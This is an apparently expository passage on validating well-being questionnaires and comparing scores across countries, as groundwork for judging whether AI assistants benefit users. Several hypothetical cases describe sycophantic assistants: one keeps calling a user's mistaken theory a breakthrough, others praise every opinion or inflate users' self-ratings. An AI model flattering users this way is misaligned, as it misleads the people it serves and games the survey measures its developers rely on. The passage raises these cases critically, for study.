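### Other measures and other groups

Scores should also correlate much more with measures of related things than with measures of unrelated ones. In Korea, the total score correlated at −0.62 with a depression questionnaire and at −0.50 with one for anxiety. The correlations with smoking, drinking and exercise were only −0.12, 0.03 and 0.17. Ha and colleagues count both the strong and the weak correlations as evidence of validity. The result for depression is reassuring, but the one for exercise is harder to interpret. Health is one of the six domains, so a strong correlation with exercise could just as easily have counted as evidence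 of validity.

Many of these checks compare one self-report with another. Kalfoss and colleagues, for example, compared the WHOQOL-BREF's domain scores with the two general questions on the same form. People who answer every question cheerfully will raise such correlations. Evidence from outside the questionnaire is more convincing. Alexandrova and Haybron describe an early test of the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular five-question measure. The scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview. Psychologists consider that adequate, although it means the two measures share less than a fifth of their variation.

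Researchers can also compare groups they already know differ. In Guangzhou, people with a chronic illness averaged 60.7 out of 100 for physical health, and everyone else averaged 67.5, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. The gaps were much smaller for the psychological (0.15) and social (0.18) domains, and there was no significant gap for environment. We would expect roughly this pattern if the domains measure what they are named for, although the ill people were also older and less educated.

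This test works only if researchers know beforehand which group is worse off. That is easy for physical health, where they can compare ill people with healthy ones, but it is much harder to find a group known to have more meaning in life or better character. A developer also can't start from a group of users known to be better off because of an assistant, since that is what the developer is trying to find out.

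### What the tests leave unexamined

Alexandrova and Haybron accept the basic logic of validation, which is that a measure should start from a plausible theory of the construct, people's answers should track the construct, and the scores should fit whatever else we know. Scientists developed thermometers in a similar way, correcting their instruments and their ideas about temperature against each other. But Alexandrova and Haybron object that well-being researchers in practice concentrate on correlations and neglect the theory.

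This helps explain why two measures can pass the usual tests and still disagree about what matters. Very different results can all look plausible, because almost everything seems to correlate with well-being and people commonly believe both that money buys happiness and that it doesn't.

Statistics can also determine what a questionnaire covers. Alexandrova and Haybron give the example of PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire. Its designers used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness, anxiety and tranquillity, which seem much more important to how well someone's life is going. Alexandrova and Haybron want validation to also test for *normative validity*, which is whether a measure reflects what is important about its construct. They say it should at least count against a measure if its construct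 isn't important under any theory of well-being.

Lange and Grünbaum (2023) explain in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* that psychometricians, who specialize in psychological measurement, need a theory of well-being to decide which correlations to expect from a questionnaire. The results then test the theory and the questionnaire together. If the correlations keep coming out wrong, researchers have to revise one or the other, and a theory that survives repeated tests has earned some trust.

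There is also a practical answer, reported in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (Fumagalli, 2022), that a science of well-being would never begin if it waited for philosophers, who have disagreed about the subject for thousands of years. Researchers still consider values in the meantime. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova acknowledges that developers of medical scales make many value judgments and consult the people the scales are for, as the WHOQOL Group did in its focus groups.

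The practical answer is a good reason to start measuring, but it does not justify defining benefit as a survey score. Lange and Grünbaum argue that the theoretical answer works only if survey data can overturn a theory of well-being. They imagine two scales for university students, one based on the theory that well-being is developing one's abilities and the other on the theory that it is pleasure. If the pleasure scale correlates better with life satisfaction, income and social life, then by the logic of validation that is evidence for the pleasure theory. Many moral philosophers would reject that inference. They think that Nozick's experience machine is a problem for hedonism whether or not anyone ever plugs in, and that no correlation could solve it.

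The Korean study also shows that a theory can fit opposite results. Ha and colleagues suggest that character correlated weakly with the other domains because flourishing goes beyond how people feel, and that finances did so because money only supports the other domains. Strong correlations would also have fitted the theory, as a sign that these domains belong to flourishing. The theory came from an explicit philosophical argument, so the Secure Flourish Measure is less open than PANAS to the criticism that researchers chose its content on statistical grounds, but the statistical tests did not check that argument.

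### Is something good for people if nearly everyone wants it?

The Secure Flourish Measure includes its first five domains because people value them for their own sake and nearly everyone wants them. VanderWeele (2017) proposes these two criteria in *On the promotion of human flourishing* as guides to what national surveys should cover. He intends the five domains as common ground that people can add to. A religious person, for example, would almost certainly add communion with God.

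VanderWeele presents both points as plausible claims, not survey findings. They are easier to believe about the domains than about the questions. He wrote the two character questions himself because he found essentially no short, general measures of virtue. He meant the question about always promoting good to cover prudence and justice, and the question about giving up happiness now for more later to cover fortitude and temperance. Someone who thinks of good character mainly as kindness may want good character without accepting that these questions measure it.

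Even if everyone values the five domains, we need a further premise to conclude that they are good for people. One candidate is a desire theory, which says that getting what we want is good for us. On this theory, other people's agreement is irrelevant. Character would benefit a woman because she wants it, and the rare person who doesn't care about it would gain nothing from having more. A developer who accepted this theory should ask each user what they want instead of scoring everyone on the same list. VanderWeele does not seem to accept it. He argues that a person could be satisfied with life while being depraved, friendless or dependent on narcotics, and that we would not call this flourishing. That judgment about what a good life is does not depend on what the person wants.

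Wide agreement could also be evidence of value, just as agreement among witnesses is evidence of what happened, but only if people reached their views independently. Human desires have shared origins in evolution and upbringing, which could lead nearly everyone to want something whether or not it benefits them. Social status may be an example. Most people want others to look up to them, and many seem to want this for its own sake, but it is doubtful that having higher status than others in itself makes a life go better. If status meets both criteria, then the criteria are too broad.

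People also value things for their own sake without seeing them as benefits to themselves, such as the survival of a forest or the happiness of grandchildren they will never meet. A man may likewise want to be honest because other people deserve it, even when he loses his job for it. His honesty might still be good for him, but the fact that he values it for its own sake does not show that.

Near-universal endorsement is a sensible way to choose what to ask about, which is how VanderWeele proposes to use it. A developer that measures what nearly all users want is less likely to be imposing its own ideals on them. And any theory on which things nearly everyone wants, such as health and friendship, did people no good would need a strong defense.

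Validating a survey does not explain why the things it lists are good for people. Fumagalli distinguishes theories that only list what is good for people from theories that also say what makes those things good. A list may be enough in familiar cases, but AI companions are unfamiliar. A woman who talks to one every evening might sincerely give the top answer to "I am content with my friendships and relationships". If relationships are good because people enjoy them, she has what makes them good, but if they are good because two people know and care about each other, she may not. People can agree that relationships matter without deciding between these explanations, so a developer cannot learn from their agreement which one is right.

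## Do the scores mean the same thing in different countries?

Most of the validation studies described so far tested a questionnaire within a single country. A company whose assistant has users in many countries also needs to know whether it can compare scores across those countries. In the first round of the Global Flourishing Study, Indonesia had the highest average on the ten questions that are not about finances, at 8.47 out of 10, and Japan had the lowest, at 5.93. Japan is much richer, and its people live longer. Indonesians may still be flourishing more, but people in the two countries may also answer such questions differently. We can't tell from the averages how much each contributes to the gap.

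### How equally good lives get different scores

To compare countries, researchers add one term, the intercept, to the factor model:

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i F + e_i$$

As before, $F$ is a person's level on the construct, $\lambda_i$ is the loading, and the error $e_i$ averages to zero. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected answer from someone at zero on the construct. It includes anything that shifts a whole country's answers to that question regardless of how people are doing, such as modesty or an unusually strong word in the translation.

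Suppose people in two countries have equally good relationships, with an average of 5 on the construct, and the loading is 0.8 in both. The intercept is 3 in the first country but 2 in the second, where people think it boastful to call their friendships satisfying. The first country's average answer is 3 + 0.8 × 5, or 7, and the second's is 2 + 0.8 × 5, or 6. The averages differ by a point even though relationships are equally good in both countries.

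Loadings can differ too. If the loading were 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, the same real improvement in people's relationships would raise the average answer twice as much in the first country.

A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of what it measures give the same answers on average, whatever group they belong to. Researchers test for it across countries by fitting a statistical model to all the countries' data at once and requiring more of the model's parameters to be equal across countries at each step.

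| Level of invariance | What has to match | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor | The general structure, but no numbers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Changes in the construct, and how it relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels |

If requiring equal intercepts makes the model fit much worse, researchers often let some intercepts differ and hold the others equal. If that restores the fit, they call the result *partial scalar invariance*. Any comparison of averages then depends on the questions whose intercepts are still held equal.

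### What the tests found

Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele (2019), in *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings*, tested the Secure Flourish Measure on nearly 9,000 people in five countries. The Americans were customers of a financial institution, while the people in Sri Lanka, Cambodia, China and Mexico made clothes for one global brand. The questions fell into the same six domains everywhere and the loadings matched well, but the intercepts did not. The model's fit recovered when they let the intercepts differ for questions on meaning, character and health. They explain that people in some countries may agree more readily with these questions without having more meaning, better character or better health.

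Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues still call the measure culturally universal and compare the countries' averages, but partial invariance is weak support for doing so. Each domain has only two questions, so once one intercept can vary, the comparison depends entirely on the other question. The health results show how such a comparison could mislead. After weighting for age and sex, the Cambodian workers scored about 1.6 points higher than the Americans. Yet in 2015 a 60-year-old could expect another 10.5 years of healthy life in Cambodia, compared with 18.1 in the United States. Part of the gap in scores may come from comparing factory workers, who have to be fit enough to work, with bank customers. The researchers found the health results the most perplexing in the study.

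A much larger test used the five-question Satisfaction with Life Scale. *Life satisfaction around the world*, by Swami, Stieger and colleagues, used answers from 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. It split some nations into separate groups by the language people answered in, which made 72 groups in all.

Both teams used the comparative fit index, on which a perfect fit scores 1. Researchers usually treat the intercepts as not matching if requiring them to be equal lowers the index by more than about 0.01.

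| | Same structure | Same loadings as well | Same intercepts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Flourish Measure, 5 countries | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.945 |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale, 72 groups | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.853 |

All five questions of the Satisfaction with Life Scale had matching loadings and intercepts in only seven of the 72 groups. To compare the others, Swami and colleagues dropped three groups and required a match on just two questions, one of which was "I am satisfied with my life". "The conditions of my life are excellent" matched least well across groups. Perhaps people in some places think a life can be satisfying without excellent conditions, or the word for "excellent" is stronger in some languages. In earlier interviews that Swami and colleagues cite, Germans thinking about life satisfaction focused on basic needs such as a place to live, while Chinese participants talked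 about good living conditions such as a high income.

French-speaking Canadians ranked highest in the resulting list, but 88 per cent of that sample were women, and the Japanese sample was entirely female. Even with perfect invariance, scores from these samples could not show how the countries rank.

In six countries people could answer in more than one language. The intercepts did not fully match between languages in any of the six, though they came close in three, so a company that lets users choose their language could have trouble comparing scores even within one country. The intercepts did match between men and women, and between younger and older adults. A company can therefore compare the satisfaction of older and younger users with more confidence than that of Brazilians and Poles.

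The WHOQOL-BREF's four domains do not fit equally well everywhere, which raises doubts about comparing its scores across countries. The Norwegian and Guangzhou studies do not settle these doubts because they did not compare intercepts between countries. Developing the questionnaire in fifteen cities at once probably made the questions more widely relevant, but a score of 60 may still mean different things in Bangkok and Zagreb.

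Answers to the twelve questions of the Secure Flourish Measure also correlate much more strongly in some countries than in others. In the 22-country data that Zambelli and colleagues analysed, the average correlation between answers was about 0.22 in Egypt and 0.67 in Hong Kong. By the formula in the last section, that implies a Cronbach's alpha of roughly 0.77 in Egypt and 0.96 in Hong Kong. Someone in Hong Kong with a composite score of 7 has probably answered around 7 to most of the questions, while someone in Egypt with the same score is more likely to have some very high answers and some very low ones. Models with a separate network for each country also fitted the data better than a model with one shared network. In most countries, for instance, people who rated their mental health higher were also more satisfied with life, even with their other answers held constant, but this link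 was absent in Kenya and South Africa.

Interviews from the study's preparation suggest some reasons for such differences. Interviewers asked 116 people, about five in most countries, to put certain questions into their own words, including two of the twelve. Most people understood the questions, and their explanations had a common core. For example, people almost everywhere explained the question about being able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later as being about some kind of sacrifice. But the Egyptians' explanations varied so much that the researchers could not agree on what they had in common. Five people cannot represent a country, so the interviews are better for finding possible misunderstandings than for showing how common they are.

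### Habits of answering

People also have habits in using a scale that have little to do with the question. Some prefer the ends, some prefer the middle, and some agree with nearly everything. Many use only 0, 5 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers call these habits *response styles*, and they vary with culture and education.

An invariance test can find a response style that affects some questions more than others, but it can miss one that affects all of them. Suppose every question has a loading of 0.8, and people in one country answer 0.8 points lower on everything out of modesty. Their expected answer to any question is

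$$(\tau_i - 0.8) + 0.8F = \tau_i + 0.8(F - 1)$$

The right-hand side describes a country whose people are one point worse off but don't share this modesty. The two countries would produce the same averages and correlations, so no analysis of the answers could tell them apart. A questionnaire could therefore pass the scalar test perfectly and still rank the modest country too low.

Researchers can look for a shift like this by asking everyone to rate the same short description of a fictional person's life. If Indonesians rate that life two points higher than Japanese respondents do, much of the gap between the two groups' ratings of their own lives may come from how they use the scale. This works only if people in both countries picture the fictional life the same way.

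General optimism or modesty cannot explain every difference between countries. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, point out that people in richer countries evaluate their lives more highly on average but report less meaning. A general tendency to answer high or low would move both scores in the same direction. But the pattern could also appear if people in richer countries gave lower answers to the meaning questions than people in poorer countries with the same sense of meaning. Those questions were among those whose intercepts differed in the five-country test. The finding may well be right, but it needs evidence other than average answers.

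### Two questions, two rankings

The World Happiness Report ranks nearly 160 countries each year using a single question. People are asked to imagine a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on. The Global Flourishing Study asks the same question, and shortly afterwards asks how satisfied people are with life as a whole. Only the satisfaction question is part of the Secure Flourish Measure.

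*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) found that the two questions do not rank countries in much the same order, even though both are about life as a whole. The correlation between the two rankings of 22 countries was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Egypt came near the top for satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, although the same Egyptians answered both questions.

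The individual answers are even stranger. The most common satisfaction score among Egyptians was 10, whichever step of the ladder they chose, and 14 per cent of them gave a 5 on the ladder and a 10 for satisfaction. In Tanzania, people who put themselves on the bottom step most often gave 0 for satisfaction too, but nearly half as many gave 10. It is hard to think of a level of well-being that would lead someone to answer 0 to one question and 10 to the other. Some of these respondents may have answered almost at random.

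One explanation is that the two questions measure different things, such as status for the ladder and contentment for the other. If so, countries should still rank in a similar order on each question from one survey to the next. The author checked this against the Gallup World Poll and the World Values Survey, another long-running international survey.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
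| Satisfaction and ladder, both in the Gallup World Poll | 0.92 |
| Ladder in the Gallup World Poll and in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.80 |
| Satisfaction in the World Values Survey, ladder in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.75 |
| Satisfaction and ladder, both in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.59 |
| Satisfaction in the World Values Survey and in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.56 |
| Satisfaction in the Gallup World Poll and in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.23 |

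The lowest figure compares only 17 countries, with answers collected more than a decade apart, so some of the disagreement could be real change. Even so, all three of the weakest correlations involve the satisfaction question in the Global Flourishing Study, while the ladder question from the same survey agrees fairly well with other surveys. This may be partly because interviewers told people to keep thinking of the ladder before asking them about happiness and satisfaction, an instruction the author calls unusual. The paper does not show that this caused the weak correlations, and its author finds no single fault that explains all the discrepancies. But the happiness and satisfaction questions are both part of the Secure Flourish Measure, so they affect any country ranking based on it.

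The same paper found more agreement on which characteristics go along with a better life. It estimated how 15 characteristics, including income, unemployment, marriage and exercise, related to people's answers on satisfaction and on the ladder, which gave 330 pairs of estimates across the 22 countries. The pairs mostly agreed well, even in Egypt, and only one, for gender in Tanzania, conflicted starkly. On both measures, unemployment went with much lower scores in nearly every country. The paper concludes that research on what determines life evaluations is more robust than the rankings.

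The two questions give similar estimates, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what affects well-being, but many of the estimates vary widely between countries. Also, the same people answered both questions in one interview, so a habit common among less educated people, such as rounding to 0, 5 or 10, could distort both sets of estimates in the same way. This is less of a problem in a randomized trial, because random assignment gives each group about the same mix of education and habits.

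### Are the steps the same size?

Averaging scores assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is worth the same as the step from 8 to 9, but respondents tell us only that 9 is better than 8. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that we can almost never tell from such answers which of two groups is happier on average.

Suppose everyone in group A answers 6, while half of group B answers 3 and the other half 8. A's average answer is 6 and B's is 5.5. But suppose answers of 3, 6 and 8 correspond to actual well-being levels of 3, 4 and 8. Higher answers still mean higher well-being, but A's average well-being is 4 and B's is 5.5, so B is better off on average.

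Bond and Lang show that the problem is general. Say well-being follows a bell curve in each group, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in A, and a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2 in B. If we stretch the scale by replacing each value $h$ with $e^h$, the average becomes

$$e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

where μ is the original mean and σ the standard deviation. That gives $e^{6.5}$ for A and $e^{7.5}$ for B, which puts B ahead. Whenever two bell curves have different spreads, some stretching or squeezing of the scale will reverse the order of their averages.

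One reply is that such a stretch may be absurd. On the exponential scale, the step from 9 to 10 is worth about 8,000 times as much as the step from 0 to 1, which hardly anyone believes. This reply is good when the averages are far apart but weaker when they are close, as they probably would be for two versions of an assistant, because a much milder stretch could then reverse their order.

Researchers can also compare medians, because stretching the scale cannot change which group's middle person is better off. But the median doesn't show how badly off the people at the bottom are. For a fuller check, researchers can compare the share of each group at or above every step of the scale. If group A's share is never smaller than group B's, and is larger for at least one step, then A's average is higher however unequal the steps are.

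That check assumes that people in different groups who give the same answer are equally well off on average. This is a reasonable starting assumption for two groups of Egyptian users randomly assigned different versions of an assistant, but it is exactly what is in doubt when comparing Egypt with Japan.

### Phone or web

How a survey reaches people can also affect their answers. This is the main measurement point in a recent dispute about the Global Flourishing Study, though the dispute is mostly about publishing. In *A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study*, Blanchflower (2026) examined eight single-country papers and a summary paper. Blanchflower's main charge is that these nine papers repeat results that had already appeared in 91 other papers by the same group, and cite only 15 of the full 100. Blanchflower also argues that many of the survey's questions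 measure basically the same thing.

VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that the country results had appeared before, spread across the online supplements of dozens of papers. They explain that the country papers bring these results together and state that they do so, and that the journal's editors knew of the plan. They disagree most strongly with the idea that one or two questions could measure all of well-being, and give examples of patterns that differ between questions and between countries. For instance, flourishing rises with education in most countries but falls with it in Australia and Hong Kong.

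The argument over publishing norms affects how much confidence the literature deserves, since a hundred papers on one set of answers are not a hundred independent confirmations. The study team itself advises researchers not to give the survey undue weight when they pool results from many studies. But settling the argument would not show whether scores are comparable between countries.

The criticism about survey mode matters for comparisons between countries. Everyone in Hong Kong, Sweden and the United States answered online, while in Argentina, the Philippines, Poland, South Africa and Turkey some people answered online and others by phone. People may present themselves differently to an interviewer than in an online survey. Online respondents can also click the same number all the way down a page, which might help to explain why the answers in Hong Kong correlate so highly.

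In the five mixed countries, Blanchflower compared the ladder answers of phone and web respondents by age. Below age 85, the web group's averages were 0.5 to 0.9 points higher. Scores fell until middle age and then rose among phone respondents, but mostly rose with age among web respondents. A researcher could reach different conclusions about young people depending on which group they studied.

These figures should be read with caution. The critique reports 17,429 phone and 8,900 web respondents in the five countries, but its age comparison gives 9,084 for phone and 17,405 for web, so someone may have swapped the labels or the sample sizes. By the first set of counts, more than half of the phone respondents were Polish and nearly half of the web respondents were Filipino, so part of the gap may also reflect differences between Poland and the Philippines.

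VanderWeele and colleagues agree that survey mode (phone or online) probably affects the results, but say its effect is hard to estimate because Gallup didn't assign it at random. Gallup used the phone more in poorer countries with unreliable internet, and within countries it used the two modes to recruit different kinds of people. In *Exploring the Nuances of Well-Being*, a shorter public reply, VanderWeele calls the criticism about survey mode "quite reasonable". The team sees the survey mainly as 23 linked studies, one for each participating country or territory. Each participant keeps the same mode from year to year, which makes changes within a country easier to trust than differences between countries.

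### Which comparisons a company can use

A company should not use these scores to say that its users in one country are better off than its users in another. A randomized trial within one country avoids most of the difficulty, because the two groups share an intercept and it drops out when we subtract:

$$(\tau + \lambda \bar{F}_{\text{new}}) - (\tau + \lambda \bar{F}_{\text{old}}) = \lambda(\bar{F}_{\text{new}} - \bar{F}_{\text{old}})$$

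The letters with bars are the average levels of the construct among users of the new and old versions. Random assignment also gives each group about the same share of modest people, speakers of each language, and people who prefer the phone.

Without random assignment, a difference in where users live can look like a benefit of the new version. Suppose 60 per cent of the new version's users are Indonesian and 40 per cent Japanese, while the old version has the opposite mix. If users score like people from their countries in the Global Flourishing Study, the new version's average will be 7.45 and the old version's 6.95, even if neither version has affected anyone. A company running a worldwide trial should randomize within each country, calculate the difference between versions in each, and then combine the differences.

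Fixed thresholds have the same weakness as rankings. Ruan and colleagues would block a deployment if an important dimension of flourishing fell below an agreed level. If that level were 7 in every country, Japan's scores would probably be too low before the assistant was deployed, while Indonesia's could drop by a whole point and still be high enough. A better limit would be a maximum loss relative to a control group in the same country.

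Companies may also want to know whether an assistant helps more in one country than in another. This comparison requires matching loadings but not matching intercepts, and the loadings matched reasonably well in both of the large tests described above. Researchers should report these effects in points on the scale rather than dividing them by the standard deviation, as is common, because a composite's standard deviation depends on how closely the answers correlate. If single answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 in both Egypt and Hong Kong, the composite's would be about 1.3 in Egypt and 2.1 in Hong Kong. The same gain of 0.2 points would then look more than 50% larger in Egypt.

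Random assignment does not make scores comparable if the assistant changes how people use the scale. An assistant that taught its users to describe everything in glowing terms could raise their intercepts (the ratings they give at a fixed level of well-being) without changing their lives. Researchers can test whether intercepts match between users of the two versions, but the test would not detect the habit if it raised every answer in proportion to its loading (how strongly that answer tracks well-being). To rule that out, a company would need evidence other than users' own ratings, such as reports from people who know them.

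## What do the instruments leave out?

A randomized trial within one country avoids most problems of comparison, but it can detect changes only in what the questionnaire covers. Someone who got all their news from an assistant could become badly misinformed and still give the same twelve answers on the Secure Flourish Measure.

### What each list covers

Psychologists and philosophers have drawn up many other lists of what makes a life good. VanderWeele and Teubner mention two well-known ones from psychology. Carol Ryff's has six components: autonomy, personal growth, self-acceptance, purpose in life, positive relations with others, and environmental mastery, which means managing the demands of everyday life. Martin Seligman's PERMA model takes its name from positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, and accomplishment. By engagement Seligman means absorption in an activity, not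 the time users spend in an app.

Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness as well as the goods mentioned earlier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten *capabilities*, things that a just society would make everyone able to do or be, whether or not they choose to.

The table compares these lists on eight goods. Entries for the three instruments are based on their questions and indicators, and entries for the other lists are based on their stated components. A dash means the list has nothing on that good.

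| Good | WHOQOL-BREF | Better Life Index | Secure Flourish Measure | Ryff | PERMA | Parfit | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | – | – | – | Autonomy | – | Liberty | Planning one's own life |
| Knowledge and true belief | Access to information | School test results | – | – | – | Knowledge; not being deceived | Educated thought |
| Achievement | – | – | – | Personal growth, in part | Accomplishment | Developing one's abilities | – |
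| Meaning | Whether life feels meaningful | – | Worthwhile activities; purpose | Purpose in life | Meaning | – | – |
| Character | – | – | Promoting good; giving up happiness now for more later | – | – | Moral goodness | Concern for others, in part |
| Spirituality | – | – | – | – | – | – | Freedom of religion |
| Civic life | – | Voter turnout; having a say in government | – | – | – | – | Political participation |
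| Environment | Healthy surroundings | Air pollution; extreme heat | – | – | – | – | Living in relation to nature |

The Secure Flourish Measure covers only two of the eight, although the longer survey that contains it has questions on freedom and religion. The measure is the only one of the three instruments with anything on character. VanderWeele included it because psychologists' composite measures often left out virtue.

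None of the three instruments covers autonomy, which is a common omission. *Psychometric Properties of Flourishing Scales From a Comprehensive Well-Being Assessment* reports a comparison of four prominent measures, including Seligman's. All four covered relationships and meaning or purpose, but only one covered autonomy.

Survey headings are often broader than the questions under them, which can be misleading. The WHOQOL-BREF has a facet called "freedom, physical safety and security", but its one question is about how safe people feel. Another facet covers thinking, learning, memory and concentration, but respondents rate only their concentration. The only question on spirituality is the one about meaning, though WHO publishes a separate questionnaire for researchers who want to study spirituality properly.

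### Goods with no question

VanderWeele and Teubner regard reasoning as part of flourishing itself, but none of the twelve questions in their questionnaire is about reasoning or knowledge. They argue that people who outsource their reasoning, creativity or relationships to AI give up on a good life. They expect students to become worse writers if they routinely have AI write their essays. So by their own account, an assistant could damage its users' flourishing in a way the questionnaire would not detect.

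They might answer that the damage would show up eventually, because they expect poorer knowledge to make people less able to improve their health, happiness and communities in the long term. That is plausible for false beliefs about medicine or money, but a woman who is wrong about her country's history, or about whether her husband was faithful, may never suffer for it in any of the six domains. A student who never learns to construct an argument may not notice until years after a trial has ended.

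Adding a question to the surveys would not show whether users' beliefs are true. People who hold a false belief think it is true, so asking them whether they are well informed measures their confidence more than their knowledge. A developer would have to test users on subjects they had discussed with the assistant, much as the OECD tests 15-year-olds in maths instead of asking them how good they are at it.

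Self-reports of autonomy have a similar weakness. Ryff's questionnaire includes a statement about having confidence in one's own opinions even when they go against the consensus. An assistant that praised every opinion could make users agree more strongly with that statement while doing more and more of their thinking for them.

### Goods scored only by how they feel

Some goods do have a survey question, but the answer reflects only how things seem to the respondent. Nozick's experience machine, discussed earlier as an objection to hedonism, shows how far this can be from the truth. A woman who has spent years in the machine, floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, might believe she is a celebrated novelist with close friends, plenty of money and excellent health. If someone added the twelve questions to her programme, she would give top marks for happiness, purpose, relationships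 and financial security, and probably for physical health too. Her composite score could be 10, although she has written nothing, sees nobody and hasn't moved for years.

A hedonist can accept that score and may explain our discomfort as attachment to the life we already know. The score is hard for VanderWeele and Teubner to accept because their definition requires her actual life and surroundings to be good.

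Ruan and colleagues describe the worry that some users develop delusional beliefs because a chatbot never criticises them. Suppose a retired engineer spends a year on a theory of gravity that his assistant keeps calling a breakthrough. He wrongly believes he has achieved something, so he finds his days more worthwhile and his purpose clearer, and his survey answers reflect that. Telling him the truth would probably lower his score for a while, so an honest assistant could do worse than a flattering one in a short trial.

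Sincere answers can also mislead. Deprived people often learn to want less, and philosophers call the resulting wants *adaptive preferences*. The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty widows did, although widows were a notoriously deprived group. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a southern Indian village without reliable clean water, who did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. The programme may well have made them less satisfied even though it did them good.

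The woman in the machine is wrong about what her life contains, which a researcher could show by checking the facts. Someone with adaptive preferences may describe their life accurately but judge it by a low standard. To detect that, the researcher needs an independent view of what people should be able to expect.

One of the twelve items is "My relationships are as satisfying as I would want them to be." A person's score on this item can rise because their friendships improve or because they want less from their friends. VanderWeele and Teubner worry that companion chatbots create unrealistic expectations of the sympathy a friend can offer, which could lower the score even if the friends hadn't changed. The WHOQOL-BREF has the same ambiguity because respondents judge their lives by their own standards and hopes.

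Adapting is not always bad. A man who loses the use of his legs and gradually finds new things to enjoy may be living well, and it would be insulting to tell him he only thinks so. Nussbaum's approach helps because it separates what people can do from how content they are. If the man could pursue other aims but prefers his new ones, his contentment is less suspect than the contentment of someone who never had a choice.

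### Goods that belong to other people

On both personal questionnaires, respondents describe their own lives. If a father spends his evenings with an assistant instead of his daughter, only he fills in the form, so it doesn't measure the effect on her. If someone uses an assistant to write abusive messages, the recipients' distress does not affect the sender's score.

This is not a defect in a measure of what is good for users, since the father might really be better off. But it matters if a developer claims that its assistant is good for people in general. VanderWeele and Teubner discuss several effects on others: software engineers may lose their jobs, errors may spread when AI-generated text becomes training data for later models, and people who never use a companion chatbot may have fewer chances to form relationships because others use one.

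Effects on other people can also distort a trial. Suppose a new version of an assistant makes its users less available to their friends, some of whom are in the group using the old version. Those friends' relationship scores fall, so the harm caused by the new version makes it look better by comparison. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomizing whole towns or schools instead of individuals.

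The Better Life Index covers whole populations, which include the father's daughter, but it leaves out people who are not yet born. The OECD has 12 separate headline indicators, including greenhouse gas emissions, threatened species and trust in other people, for the resources that future well-being depends on. But it bases the index only on the 24 indicators of current well-being, so a country could improve its score by using up resources that later generations will need.

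### A contented user who is losing friends

All three kinds of omission can affect the same person. Ruan and colleagues point out that someone's relationships can deteriorate while their loneliness score stays the same. To make such losses visible, they divide relational well-being into *engagement*, which means having relationships and spending time in them, and quality. Quality has three components:

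- **Support** is help or comfort that a person can get from others.
- **Connection** is the satisfaction of a person's need for relationships as ends in themselves.
- **Emergent goodness** is whatever is good about a relationship or community beyond what it does for any particular member.

Suppose a man starts talking to an assistant most evenings. He used to spend ten hours a week with friends and play in a pub quiz team. A year later, he spends three hours a week with friends. The assistant is good company, and he still answers 8 to both relationship questions on the Secure Flourish Measure.

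| Part | What he has lost | What the two personal questionnaires would show |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Seven hours a week with friends | Nothing, because neither has a question about time with other people |
| Support | Three of the four people he could have called if he fell ill | Probably nothing. The WHOQOL-BREF has a question on satisfaction with friends' support, but he hasn't needed any lately |
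| Connection | Friends who confided in him | Nothing, because the questions are about satisfaction and he is still satisfied |
| Emergent goodness | The quiz team, which has broken up without him | Nothing, because neither has a question about the groups people belong to |

The survey questions behind the Better Life Index would do only slightly better. A time-use survey would record the missing hours. But if asked whether he has anybody to count on in times of trouble, he could still truthfully say yes, because one person is left.

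He is also losing practice at handling disagreement. Friends object to things and ask for favours. Ruan and colleagues give the examples of collecting someone from the airport despite disliking driving, and moving to another city for a partner's career. They cite research linking willingness to sacrifice with well-being in couples, and other research linking disagreement with growth in a relationship when people work through it together. An assistant that agrees with him and needs nothing gives him no such practice. This loss doesn't quite fit into the four parts, because it is a loss of ability rather than a change in his current relationships. He may not notice it until he tries to make a new friend.

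None of this proves that he is worse off. He may have dropped friends who exhausted him, or he may like being alone. Ruan and colleagues want to supplement surveys with other indicators, such as time people spend together, divorce rates and birth rates, but these are ambiguous too. More divorces could mean that more people are escaping bad marriages. Ruan and colleagues themselves warn that greater use of support services can mean either that people are struggling or that help has become easier to get. If users' hours with friends fell by 70 per cent while their contentment stayed the same, a developer should interview them and their friends before judging whether they are worse off.

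### Adding to the lists

Supporters of these instruments can fairly reply that they never called their lists complete. VanderWeele proposed using the Secure Flourish Measure "until something more satisfactory emerges". In *How to Measure Well-Being*, VanderWeele (2021) recommends also assessing people's communities and the aspects of well-being that matter to particular cultures or religions. One AI benchmark already adds faith to the six domains.

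Some gaps reflect the Western setting of much of the research. In *A Critical Look at Flourishing*, VanderWeele (2023) says that balance and harmony may get more attention in the East than in the West. He also agrees with critics that the field has paid too little attention to justice and inequalities of power.

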